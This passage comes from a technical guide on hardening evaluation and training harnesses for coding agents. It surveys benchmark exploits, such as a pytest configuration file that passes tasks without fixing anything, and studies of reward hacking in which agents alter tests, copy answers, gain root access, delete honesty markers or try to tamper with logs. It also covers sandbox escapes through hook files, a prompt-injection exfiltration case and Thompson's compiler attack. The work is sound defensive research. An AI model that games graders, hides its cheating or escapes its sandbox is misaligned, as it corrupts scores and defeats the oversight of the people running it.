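1. The harness applies the patch to the project in a Docker container.
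2. It restores the test files that the benchmark lists to their original state.
3. It runs the tests in the same container with pytest, a test runner for Python.
4. It reads the test output and decides from it whether the patch solved the problem.

Restoring the listed files undoes any changes to the tests, but it leaves new files in place. Pytest automatically loads certain configuration files from the project, and these can contain code that changes the reported results. A patch with a nine-line file of this kind passed almost every task without fixing anything.

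The evaluator accepted test output from a place that the submitted patch could modify, so the exploit did not involve escaping from the container. Deleting the configuration file would close only this one route. The patched project and the tests also share a Python process, so the project's code can replace the test functions in memory.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a program that uses a coding agent to look for such flaws before anyone relies on a benchmark's scores. They first sorted known incidents into eight classes of flaw. BenchJack then examines a benchmark in three stages.

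1. It maps the evaluation, including the code that computes the score and every point where data from the agent reaches the grader.
2. It searches for the eight classes of flaw, with the help of programs that find risky patterns such as running text as code.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it and improves it until it raises the score on as many tasks as possible.

The exploit must start the evaluation the official way and use only information and actions available to a model in a real run. A high score therefore means that a tested model could have got the same score.

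BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited. On nine of them, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary so much that the exploit worked mainly on those involving databases. The audit also listed 219 distinct flaws, but the count is weaker evidence than the exploits, because many of the flaws affect only one task and some cannot raise a score on their own.

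In six of the ten benchmarks, the main weakness was that the agent and evaluator shared an environment, the evaluator trusted output the agent could influence, or both. FrontierSWE, for example, read the final reward from a file in a directory the agent could write to beforehand. Such flaws are especially damaging because one exploit works on nearly every task. NetArena had instead published all 5,000 reference answers for one of its applications in its public code repository.

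Putting the grader on another machine does not help if the grader runs the answer as code. AgentBench's grader ran some database answers as code, so an answer could replace the function that compared results. A harness that accepts only a number, such as the one for the falling block, avoids this problem.

A grader can mishandle even a single number. Suppose it rejects a landing time that differs from 1.01 s by more than 0.01 s. A simulator that returns NaN ("not a number") will pass, because any such comparison with NaN is false. The grader should instead accept a time only if the difference is at most 0.01 s. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, had a similar gap. When scoring caused an error, its grader returned no score, and later code did not treat this as a failure.

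Repairs were much less effective than they first appeared. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, which stopped almost all the original exploits. But when they ran BenchJack again, it found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, remained highly exploitable.

Two more rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on those four benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, but a stronger attacker still might. The four also had better designs to begin with, including stronger isolation. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs a new design if the agent and evaluator share a process.

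### Why rewarded cheating becomes more frequent

A corrupted score does more damage in training than in a single test, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. OpenAI's August report describes two such cases.

In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, which gave it access to the original. It submitted an exact copy and received a reward.

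In the other case, the agent used its browser's root privileges to set the time of a social-media post. It gained root access by changing the system's rules about who may act as administrator, and it too received a reward.

OpenAI does not report that either agent tampered with the grader. The copied library behaved like the original and the post showed the required time, so a grader that checked only the result had no basis for rejecting either.

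A simple model shows how quickly such rewards can spread a shortcut. Suppose a fraction p of runs use the shortcut. An honest run earns a reward with probability a, and a shortcut with probability b. If the developer keeps only the rewarded runs and trains the model to imitate them, the new share of shortcuts is

p′ = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut, p/(1 − p), by b/a. If honest runs succeed 20% of the time (a = 0.2) and shortcuts 90% (b = 0.9), the odds grow by a factor of 4.5. A shortcut that starts in 1% of runs then reaches 4%, 17%, 48% and 81% after one to four rounds. Real training methods usually change a model more gradually, but shortcuts still become more common as long as b is larger than a. On an impossible task a is zero, so every rewarded run used a shortcut.

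OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. This fits the calculation but does not prove it, because a more capable model also finds more shortcuts. In most cases the models found answers on public websites or in version history. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

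Some agents in the July tests also tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader. They tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and to inject code into the evaluator's container. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A harness should likewise keep its logs where generated code cannot write to them.

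### How often models take shortcuts

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, divides shortcuts in coding tasks into seven behaviours. The team removed later commits from the projects' histories and disabled the network where tasks did not need it, then used an automated review to look for these behaviours in training runs of an internal model. 60.0% of the runs passed their tests.

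| Behaviour | Example with the falling block | Share of runs | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | Returns the right time only for the heights in the tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Mining the project's history | Looks for the correct simulator in old versions | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Patching with the evaluator in mind | Keeps code because of what the grader probably checks | 8.8% | 56.4% |
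| Tampering with the harness | Changes the time limit or which tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | Searches the web for a discussion of the same error | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | Downloads the correct simulator | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | Changes the expected landing time | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Runs in which the agent retrieved a finished solution passed more often than average, so training without further controls would favour this behaviour. Runs in which it tampered with the harness or tests passed less often. Tampering may still have helped, because agents may have resorted to it on tasks they were already failing. The categories are also broad. One example of test tampering is an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a bug, which is routine in programming.

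*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether coding agents would search for answers even when none were available. Gui gave eight models 20 difficult tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three runs per task. The agents could read the code but not change it. They had no network access, and Gui had removed every later commit from the projects' histories. Some agents still searched for later versions, tried to recover deleted data from the version-control system or scanned the whole disk for hidden tests.

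Such attempts occurred on 18 of the 20 tasks. The two exceptions, correcting an email address and adding a file type, were among the easier tasks. Gui gives no overall rate, but in his tables for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, 43 of the 80 combinations of model and task had at least one attempt. That count includes all eight models on a build failure, where Gui considers searching the installed packages ordinary engineering. Without that task, the count is 35 of 72, or 49%.

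This is a high rate for an environment with nothing to find, though Gui's definition includes merely listing the system's library directories. Claude Opus 4.8, which he tested separately, searched packages only on the build failure. Gui did not test any GPT models. He believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. The calculation above makes this plausible, but he did not examine how they were trained.

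Both studies concern programming tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used text-based games, which are closer to simulators, and planted opportunities to cheat in them. In some games the agent could read the game's source code, which contained a deliberate bug. In others, a hidden file held the solution. A program recorded a cheat whenever an agent exploited the bug or opened the file, so the result did not depend on anyone interpreting the agent's reasoning.

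Twelve models exploited the bug in an average of 34.8% of three-game sequences and opened the hidden solution in 12.7%. The 12.7% figure may be inflated, because opening the file out of curiosity also counted as cheating. The average across all four types of cheating, including two that involved an opponent's instructions, was 17.2%. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of sequences, so a model's good behaviour when it has one kind of opportunity to cheat is weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

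Harder games led to more cheating in most of the five models that Roth and colleagues studied in detail. Forbidding cheating in the prompt made it less frequent but did not eliminate it. In another test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in the conversation. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. After a model tampers, the harness should therefore start the next attempt in a new conversation.

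Some hard tasks are faulty. The Qwen team found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were far more common among tasks that no run had solved. In one of its examples, the test accepted only a message containing a typo, so a correct program would fail.

### Grading in a clean sandbox

The harness can prevent most tampering by grading the answer somewhere the generator has never worked. This takes six steps for the falling block.

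1. Build the generator's image without the withheld tests, expected times or grading code.
2. When the generator finishes, export only the declared answer, here one Python file that contains the simulator. Check its name, type and size, and refuse links to other files.
3. Destroy the sandbox, along with any changed settings and programs still running in the background.
4. Start a clean sandbox from a known image, with no network, and copy the simulator into it.
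5. Only now add the files needed for grading. In this case they contain starting heights but no expected times.
6. Compute the score outside. The harness reads each landing time as a number, compares it with the expected value and measures the duration with its own clock.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, keeps each task's tests in a separate directory from the agent's workspace, and the instructions for building the image copy only the workspace. The tests become available after the agent has finished. If they are copied into the agent's old sandbox, a changed interpreter or a program left running there can still affect the result, so the old sandbox has to be destroyed first.

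A clean sandbox alone would not have protected SWE-bench, because the harmful configuration file was part of the submitted patch and the harness would have copied it into the new container. Exporting only the expected source files keeps that file out. But a permitted source file can still contain code that replaces test functions in memory, so the score also has to come from a process that the submitted code cannot change.

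A simulator is easy to separate from its grader because it takes a state and returns the next one. Most software tests are harder to separate from the code they test because they import it. An engineer can rewrite them to run in one process and send requests to the code in another. If the tests and the code must share an environment, Wang and colleagues recommend using the operating system's permissions to stop the agent's code from writing to the grader's files.

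The second sandbox costs little. By Pydantic's measurement, 10,000 extra Docker starts take about 33 minutes.

The engineer should also test the grader. An empty answer should score zero, a correct simulator should get full marks, and a simulator with the Moon's gravity should fail. Wang and colleagues treat any score above zero for an empty answer as a flaw, but WorkBuddy Bench accepts a task if the unchanged workspace scores up to 0.3. That allowance may be reasonable when some tests pass at the start, but in training it would reward a generator for doing nothing.

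### What clean grading misses

Clean grading shows whether the exported answer works, but not how the generator obtained it. If the generator copied a correct simulator from the project's version history, the copy would pass every step. IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories.

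An engineer who only needs a working simulator can use a copied one if it passes the checks on withheld data. But when the purpose is to train a model or measure its ability, copying makes the score misleading, so the engineer has to remove the answer before the run. Deleting a branch or returning to an older version is not enough, because Git, the usual version-control system, keeps the later data until a separate clean-up removes it. The safest workspace is a plain copy of the current files with no Git history.

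The agent that copied the reference library would have passed clean grading too. Preventing the copying means protecting the library during the run, by keeping it in a separate sandbox that accepts only test inputs and returns only outputs. For the social-media post, the harness could replay the agent's recorded clicks on a clean copy of the site. The replay would leave the time unchanged, because the agent altered it in some way other than those clicks.

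If the grader is a language model, the answer can influence it. WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends, so the answer can include instructions to the judge. Models can also exploit a judge's preferences. When the Qwen team trained a model to write web pages, judges that were given only source code and still images led it to produce longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser did not have this effect. For a simulator, a numerical comparison avoids both problems.

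To catch copied answers, the harness also has to check how the generator produced them. The Qwen team did this during training with a monitor that checked commands, network access and opened files, and penalised suspicious runs. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
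| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the outcome, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor does not detect. The team regularly reviewed new runs and added the shortcuts it found to those the monitor checks for, which reduces this risk but cannot rule it out. A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although more than 40% of that model's passes came from runs with suspicious behaviour.

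## Keeping a modified simulator or runtime for later runs

When the harness deletes a sandbox after a run, the generator's changes disappear with it. Some pipelines keep the changes because a faster simulator or a better tool can be useful in later runs. A mistake in a saved change then affects every later result.

Suppose the generator again edits MuJoCo so that gravity weakens with height, using the formula g = 9.81 · (R/(R + h))², where h is the height and R is the Earth's radius. The generator enters R in kilometres, as 6371, but the simulator measures height in metres. A block dropped from 5 m lands less than 0.001 s late, so the run looks correct. From 100 m, it lands about 0.06 s late. At 400 km, gravity almost vanishes, although it should be about 8.7 m/s².

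The risk of an unnoticed fault also grows with each accepted change. If one accepted change in a hundred contains such a fault, a simulator with 80 accepted changes has a 55% chance of containing at least one.

A later run may also have permissions that the first run lacked. The run that changed the simulator may have had no network access and no secrets, while a later run that loads it may hold a password for the package mirror. An engineer therefore has to judge the risk of a saved file by the permissions of every program that will load it.

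### What can survive a run

| What persists | How it can affect a later run | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator source | Wrong physics in every run | Keep only reviewed changes |
| Installed packages | An altered library runs in every program that imports it | Rebuild the image from the lockfile |
| Caches | A compiled copy differs from the source that a reviewer read | Delete them and let a clean build create new ones |
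| Saved objects | Loading them runs code | Store only numbers and text |
| Project configuration | An editor, Git or a test runner executes commands in it | Export only the files on an allowlist |
| The agent's own harness | Changed prompts, tools or limits apply to every later task | Test each change outside the agent's reach |

Stored solutions need care too, because a generator may imitate them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small coding models with a grader that submissions could manipulate, and the models learned to manipulate it. They then gave passing submissions from these models to other models as references for new tasks. One of the small models cheated mainly with a pytest configuration file. After seeing ten of that model's submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own, Claude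 Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

A further test linked models in chains, with each model's passing submissions becoming the references for the next. On hard tasks, some chains kept producing cheats after the original cheater had left. On the full set of tasks, correct solutions generally diluted the cheats.

A rough calculation shows why task difficulty matters. Suppose a small share x of the stored solutions are cheats, and each task comes with k stored solutions as references. A fraction of about kx of the tasks then includes a cheat. If the model copies it with probability θ and solves tasks honestly at a rate u, the share of cheats in the next round is about kxθ/u. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the share grows by a factor of 1.25 per round when u is 0.4, but shrinks to 0.56 of its size when u is 0.9. A pipeline should therefore store only solutions that have passed a grader they could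 not manipulate. Code review also reduced the number of cheats in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the reviewing models rejected some genuine solutions.

### Files that tools outside the sandbox execute

Project configuration is the easiest item in the table to overlook, because a sandbox normally lets an agent write anywhere in its project. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published by Pillar Security in July, the company's Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report seven ways past the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Several of the escapes followed the same pattern.

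1. The agent, perhaps following instructions hidden in a document, writes a file in its project directory. The sandbox permits this.
2. A program outside the sandbox, such as an editor extension, reads the file as ordinary project configuration.
3. The program executes a command or another program that the file specifies, with the user's own permissions.

| Tool | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
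| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a hook file, which lists actions for certain moments in an agent's work | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor's Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in an unexpected place escaped the path rules, and the Git extension acted on it | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity |
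| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox profile allowed everything it did not forbid | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex | An allowlist approved a command by its name and ignored its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach the Docker socket | Fixed |

*CVE-2026-48124* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the hook flaw at 8.5 out of 10. Cursor ran the hook's commands when the agent's turn ended without asking the user for specific approval, so a file written in one turn could take effect again after later turns.

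According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the researchers never touched the sandboxes. That fits the hook and task files, but the permissive macOS profile and the reachable Docker socket were gaps in the sandboxes. Techzine reports that most of the seven flaws have been confirmed and resolved.

Google considered the two Antigravity findings hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project with hidden instructions. That is little reassurance for someone running an unattended pipeline, which may open thousands of unfamiliar projects without asking anyone. Pillar sells a product that monitors what happens to files that agents write, so it benefits from the conclusion that sandboxes are not enough. But the vendors' fixes independently confirm most of the flaws.

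Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program. They also recommend placing the same limits on helper programs as on the agent. An unattended simulator pipeline has nobody to approve such files, so the harness should refuse them. The harness should also never run Git, pytest or an editor in the generator's old project directory.

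### Agents that rewrite their own code

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that wrote machine-learning experiments, ran them and turned the results into papers. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its program kept relaunching itself until a person intervened.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later retelling, calls the environment a controlled sandbox, but the original paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing". The time limit was in code that the system could edit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) also recounts the episode and recommends containers, restricted internet access, and limits on storage and processes.

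*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made self-editing its main method. It started with one simple coding agent and let the agent rewrite its own tools and workflow in rounds of four steps each. The language model behind the agent stayed the same.

1. A fixed program chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
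2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The harness tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. The BenchJack audit found that SWE-bench is easy to manipulate, but some of this gain was probably real. The same agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark that was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the original.

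In another experiment, the language model sometimes invented a test report instead of running the tests. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers then ran 150 rounds in which agents earned up to two points for avoiding such inventions.

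One agent reached 1.67 points with honest improvements. Another got the full two points after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. It did this without being able to see the functions that computed the score. Hiding those functions made agents cheat less often but did not prevent cheating, because the functions depended on a log that the agent's own code produced.

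According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the researchers noticed the cheat because the archive records every change and its parent. The record helped them find the cause afterwards, but it did not stop the search from giving the cheating agent the highest score.

### An audit of harness changes

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of five systems for harness tampering. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks a condition that the improvement process depends on, whether or not the agent meant to cheat or gained from it. In one example, two lines in a larger, mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves the result.

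They classify each case by what the affected code does and by which condition it breaks. The code may run a new version of the agent (execution), score it (evaluation), decide whether to keep it (selection), store the results (recording) or pass material to later rounds (propagation). The example is a recording case, because the score was correct until the harness stored it. The table lists the seven conditions and gives an example of a breach of each, using the falling block.

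| Condition | Breach |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | Test only falls from 5 m and report the result as accuracy at all heights |
| Representational fidelity | Record a failed check as passed |
| Procedural integrity | Skip the energy check that must come before acceptance |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Read the withheld recordings |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Change the recorded landing times |
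| Provenance and source attribution | Credit the new simulator with the old one's score |
| Required-set completeness | Leave out the falls that the simulator gets wrong |

Wang, Zhang and Shao tested whether a language model could detect tampering. They created examples with known answers by having GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into real changes from three self-improving systems. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke a condition. An auditor then had to find the harmful lines in the complete change.

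GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless counterparts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about 3% of the cost. A nine-billion-parameter model trained for the task found 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so its warnings barely distinguished tampering from harmless edits.

The researchers chose Luna to audit the real records. ADAS, AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents improve agents through repeated changes. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its working files but not its harness. The last column gives the average number of findings that the final best agent had inherited or introduced.

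| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings in the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection by score did not remove some faults from the first ten rounds, and they remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most about 20 rounds, so their totals are low partly because faults had less time to accumulate.

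These rates depend on a single auditor, Luna, which sometimes flags harmless edits and sometimes misses tampering. If a round contained ten edits and Luna wrongly flagged each with a probability of 6.3%, 48% of clean rounds would be flagged. The real effect is probably smaller, because the researchers designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering and because Luna also misses about a quarter of planted cases. The audit is good evidence that such faults are common and can persist, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence. The breakdown by type is even less reliable, because Luna named the right function for only 40.2% of the planted cases and the right condition for 46.0%.

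Zhang and colleagues had reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. The audit does not necessarily contradict them, because its definition covers careless bookkeeping as well as cheating. Either way, a record that credits the wrong version is a problem for someone who relies on the score.

### A promotion procedure

Promotion means accepting a modified simulator, package or harness for later runs. The gravity edit with the wrong radius can illustrate a six-step procedure.

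1. Propose the change as a readable difference. The harness compares the old and new source files itself and shows a reviewer the changed lines. It refuses compiled files. The reviewer can see that the radius is in kilometres and the height in metres. A plain text viewer is safest for this, because opening the project in an editor could execute its configuration.
2. Build the new version from source in a clean environment without a network. Only the reviewed source comes from the generator's sandbox, while the compiler and packages come from a fixed image.
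3. Test the build with a grader that the generator cannot edit, including replay checks. A fall from 5 m would not reveal the wrong radius, but a comparison with 8.7 m/s² at 400 km would.
4. Sign the build. A signing program outside the sandbox uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's contents. Later runs verify the signature with a matching public key and refuse the file if even one byte has changed since the tests.
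5. Release it to a few runs. The harness might use the new version for 100 of the next 10,000 runs and run the old version on the same inputs. It then investigates any unexpected difference.
6. Keep the previous version. Every result should record which version produced it, so that an engineer can switch back and recompute the affected results.

A signature proves only that the file is the one that passed the tests. If the tests missed the wrong radius, the harness would sign the faulty simulator. A trial release can miss faults too. If a fault affects 1% of runs, a trial of 100 runs has a 37% chance of never triggering it.

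Testing in stages reduces the computation needed. Zhang and colleagues first gave each new agent ten SWE-bench tasks. Agents that could still edit code received 50 more, and only the top performers continued to a set of 200. A simulator pipeline can begin with a few quick fall tests and use the slow reference simulator only for versions that pass.

Restoring the old file does not undo everything, because another model may already have trained on the faulty results and later versions may contain the same edit. The engineer therefore has to withdraw every version descended from the bad one, which requires a record of each version's parent, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

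People cannot review every change in a search that produces thousands of versions. The search can keep unreviewed versions in its own isolated archive, as long as nothing outside uses them. Before a version is approved for wider use, a reviewer should read all the differences between it and the last approved version, because the most recent edit would not show a fault introduced in an earlier round.

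### What the generator must not be able to promote

The procedure works only if the generator cannot use it to change the controls that govern promotion. Four parts have to stay outside it.

| Part | What one bad change could do |
|---|---|
| Sandbox policy | Give every later run a network connection or access to secrets |
| Grader | Accept the Moon's gravity as correct |
| Logs | Hide the evidence of a failed check or a removed marker |
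| Promotion step | Accept all later changes without review or tests |

An engineer can still improve these parts, but through a separate process whose accounts and keys no sandbox can reach. The generator may suggest a change to the grader in its written report, and a person decides whether to make it.

Protecting the logs means recording events where they happen. In the marker experiment, the harness could have logged each tool call in the program that executed the tool, outside the code the agent was rewriting. The agent could then have changed its own notes without changing the log of its tool calls.

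The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and its method of choosing parents outside the agent's control. Zhang and colleagues gave limited computing power as the reason and suggested that future agents might edit them. They also raised the idea of a component that the system cannot modify from within and that can evaluate and halt the rest. For containment, this component should be in place before agents can edit the selection method, because an agent that controls selection can keep any change, including one that fails its tests.

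### Thompson's compiler

Building from reviewed source assumes that the build tools are trustworthy. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. If the generator writes the compiler as well as the simulator, the simulator's source may be correct while its binary does something else.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that reading the source of every program may not reveal this. His example was a C compiler written in C, so an older binary of the compiler has to compile each new version. The attack has four stages.

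1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password while translating it.
2. The attacker adds a second rule, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker removes both rules from the source. When anyone recompiles the clean source with the official compiler, the binary puts the rules back.

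Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report on the security of the Multics operating system. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson successfully used the attack against another group at Bell Labs, and that the group never detected it.

An honest mistake can survive in the same way. Thompson describes adding a symbol for the vertical tab, character code 11, to a compiler. The programmer first writes the number into the source and compiles it. The source can then define the symbol in terms of itself, because the binary already contains the number. Suppose a model added a built-in gravity constant to its own compiler this way, but typed 9.18 instead of 9.81. The number would no longer appear in any source file, but every new compiler would inherit it, and the block would land after 1.04 s instead of 1.01 s.

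Tests of the finished simulator would catch this mistake because it changes every fall. They would probably miss a rule that changed gravity only above the heights they cover. Source review would also miss it, so a generator that controls the compiler can defeat the first step of the promotion procedure and weaken the third.

Interpreted languages such as Python have the same problem. The interpreter is itself a compiled program, and an altered interpreter can change what correct source code does.

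### Diverse double-compiling

The standard reply to Thompson is to check a suspect compiler with an unrelated one. Henry Spencer proposed this in 1998, and Wheeler developed it under the name diverse double-compiling, which is also the subject of his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s its published source and T a trusted compiler. Let c(s, X) be the binary that compiler X produces from s.

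1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) = A. If a compiler cannot reproduce itself, for example because it puts the current time into each binary, the later comparison will not work.
2. Compile s with the trusted compiler to get B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again with B to get C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B and A will usually contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if s is the source of A, they behave the same way and must produce the same output from the same input, so C must equal A. The suspect binary never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot insert anything. If A contains a hidden rule that is absent from s, C will differ from A.

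Wheeler demonstrated the method on the small C compiler tcc, with the widely used gcc as the trusted compiler. He had to remove some optional annotations from the source of an old version of tcc before his version of gcc could compile it.

The check has several limits.

- A match proves only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source itself contains the wrong radius, the binary will contain it too.
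- It covers one binary. Another copy of the compiler may still be malicious.
- T must understand the source in the same way as A, and the compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input.
- T and the machine it runs on must not contain the same hidden rule. T need not be free of faults, but its faults must not affect this particular comparison.
- An attacker can put a self-copying rule into the source of one release and remove it from the next. Anyone who compares only the oldest and newest source will miss it. Wheeler recommends repeating the check for every release, or at least periodically.

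When a language model writes the tools, independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Two compilers from the same generator may implement the language incorrectly in the same way, and a generator with access to both could put the same rule into each. T should therefore be an established compiler that the generator has never been able to change. This also restricts the generator's choice of language. If it invents a new language and writes the compiler in that language, somebody would have to write an independent compiler for the check.

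Most simulator pipelines can avoid the problem by never promoting a compiler. The generator may propose changes to MuJoCo's source, but a standard compiler from the fixed image builds them. If a project needs a model-written compiler, the engineer should require it to be in an existing language and repeat the double compilation before accepting each new version.

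## Testing the boundary and deciding when to stop a run

A configuration file lists the actions a sandbox should block, but a typo or a forgotten setting can leave some of them allowed. An engineer can find these gaps by running a program that attempts each forbidden action from inside the sandbox.

### Six attempts at level 5

At level 5 the generator may edit MuJoCo's source and the runtime, so the test program should run with the same rights as the generator, including root if the generator has it. Before the test, the engineer places markers (random strings that occur nowhere else) in a host file and in the working directory of a second run. The engineer also needs a web server and a domain outside the network to see whether anything reaches them.

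| Attempt | Expected refusal | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Read a host file by its full path | "No such file", because the sandbox has its own disk | The host file's marker appears in no output |
| Reach an unlisted address, by name and by number | The name does not resolve, and the connection fails | The engineer's server receives neither a request nor a DNS query |
| See another run's data, on disk and on the package mirror | The sandbox shows no files or requests from the other run | The second run's marker appears in no output |
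| Write to the grader | The grader's directory does not exist in the sandbox | The hashes of the grader's files are unchanged |
| Change the network policy | Deleting the sandbox's own firewall rules may work, but the outer firewall still drops the traffic | The policy is unchanged, and the server still receives nothing |
| Survive a reset, after setting g to 1.62 m/s² and starting a background program | The new sandbox contains neither | A fall of 5 m takes 1.01 s again |

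Checks from outside the sandbox matter because an error message inside it does not prove that nothing got out. OpenAI misread some of its alerts by treating such errors as proof.

Each test of a blocked action also needs a test of a permitted one. Requests to unlisted addresses also fail when the whole network is down, so the program should check that it can still download MuJoCo from the mirror. Before the reset, it should confirm that the block takes 2.48 s to land. Without this check, the reset could appear to work when the edit had failed and there was nothing to remove.

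The engineer should repeat the tests after every change to the image, the kernel, the mirror, the harness or the network rules. The harness can run them automatically and prevent a search from starting if any test fails.

The list also has to grow, because these six attempts would have missed a leak described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine, has to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy let them through because the address was on its allowlist. Anthropic fixed the proxy so that it accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. An engineer can test for this weakness by trying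 to upload a marker to each allowlisted service with a second account's credentials.

### SandboxEval

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer list of 51 tests for Linux environments that run generated code. Nineteen look for sensitive information, 17 explore or change the file system, eight try to communicate outside the environment, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as filling the disk or gaining root access.

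The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, which runs untrusted code under gVisor and blocks almost all network traffic. Dyff stopped every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation. However, the code could read environment variables that contained keys. The researchers then reviewed whether the container needed them. The code could not send the keys out while the network was closed, but a later change to the network rules might have made that possible. On a research laptop without a sandbox, all the outside connections succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

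Many of these results are indirect. To avoid damage, the researchers checked whether a program had permission to overwrite a file instead of overwriting it, and they inferred from the blocked network that sending an email would fail. They acknowledge that these indirect tests do not guarantee that the real action would fail. An engineer can attempt the real action in a disposable copy of the sandbox that holds only markers. The suite also tests a fixed list of actions, whereas SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can find an escape on its own.

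### What clean trials prove

Repeating a fixed test 300 times adds little, because a firewall normally applies the same rule each time. A generator is less predictable, since it may write a different program in every run. Suppose it completes n runs and the engineer finds no attempt that got past the boundary. Solving the formula for replay checks for p then gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

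p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 runs |
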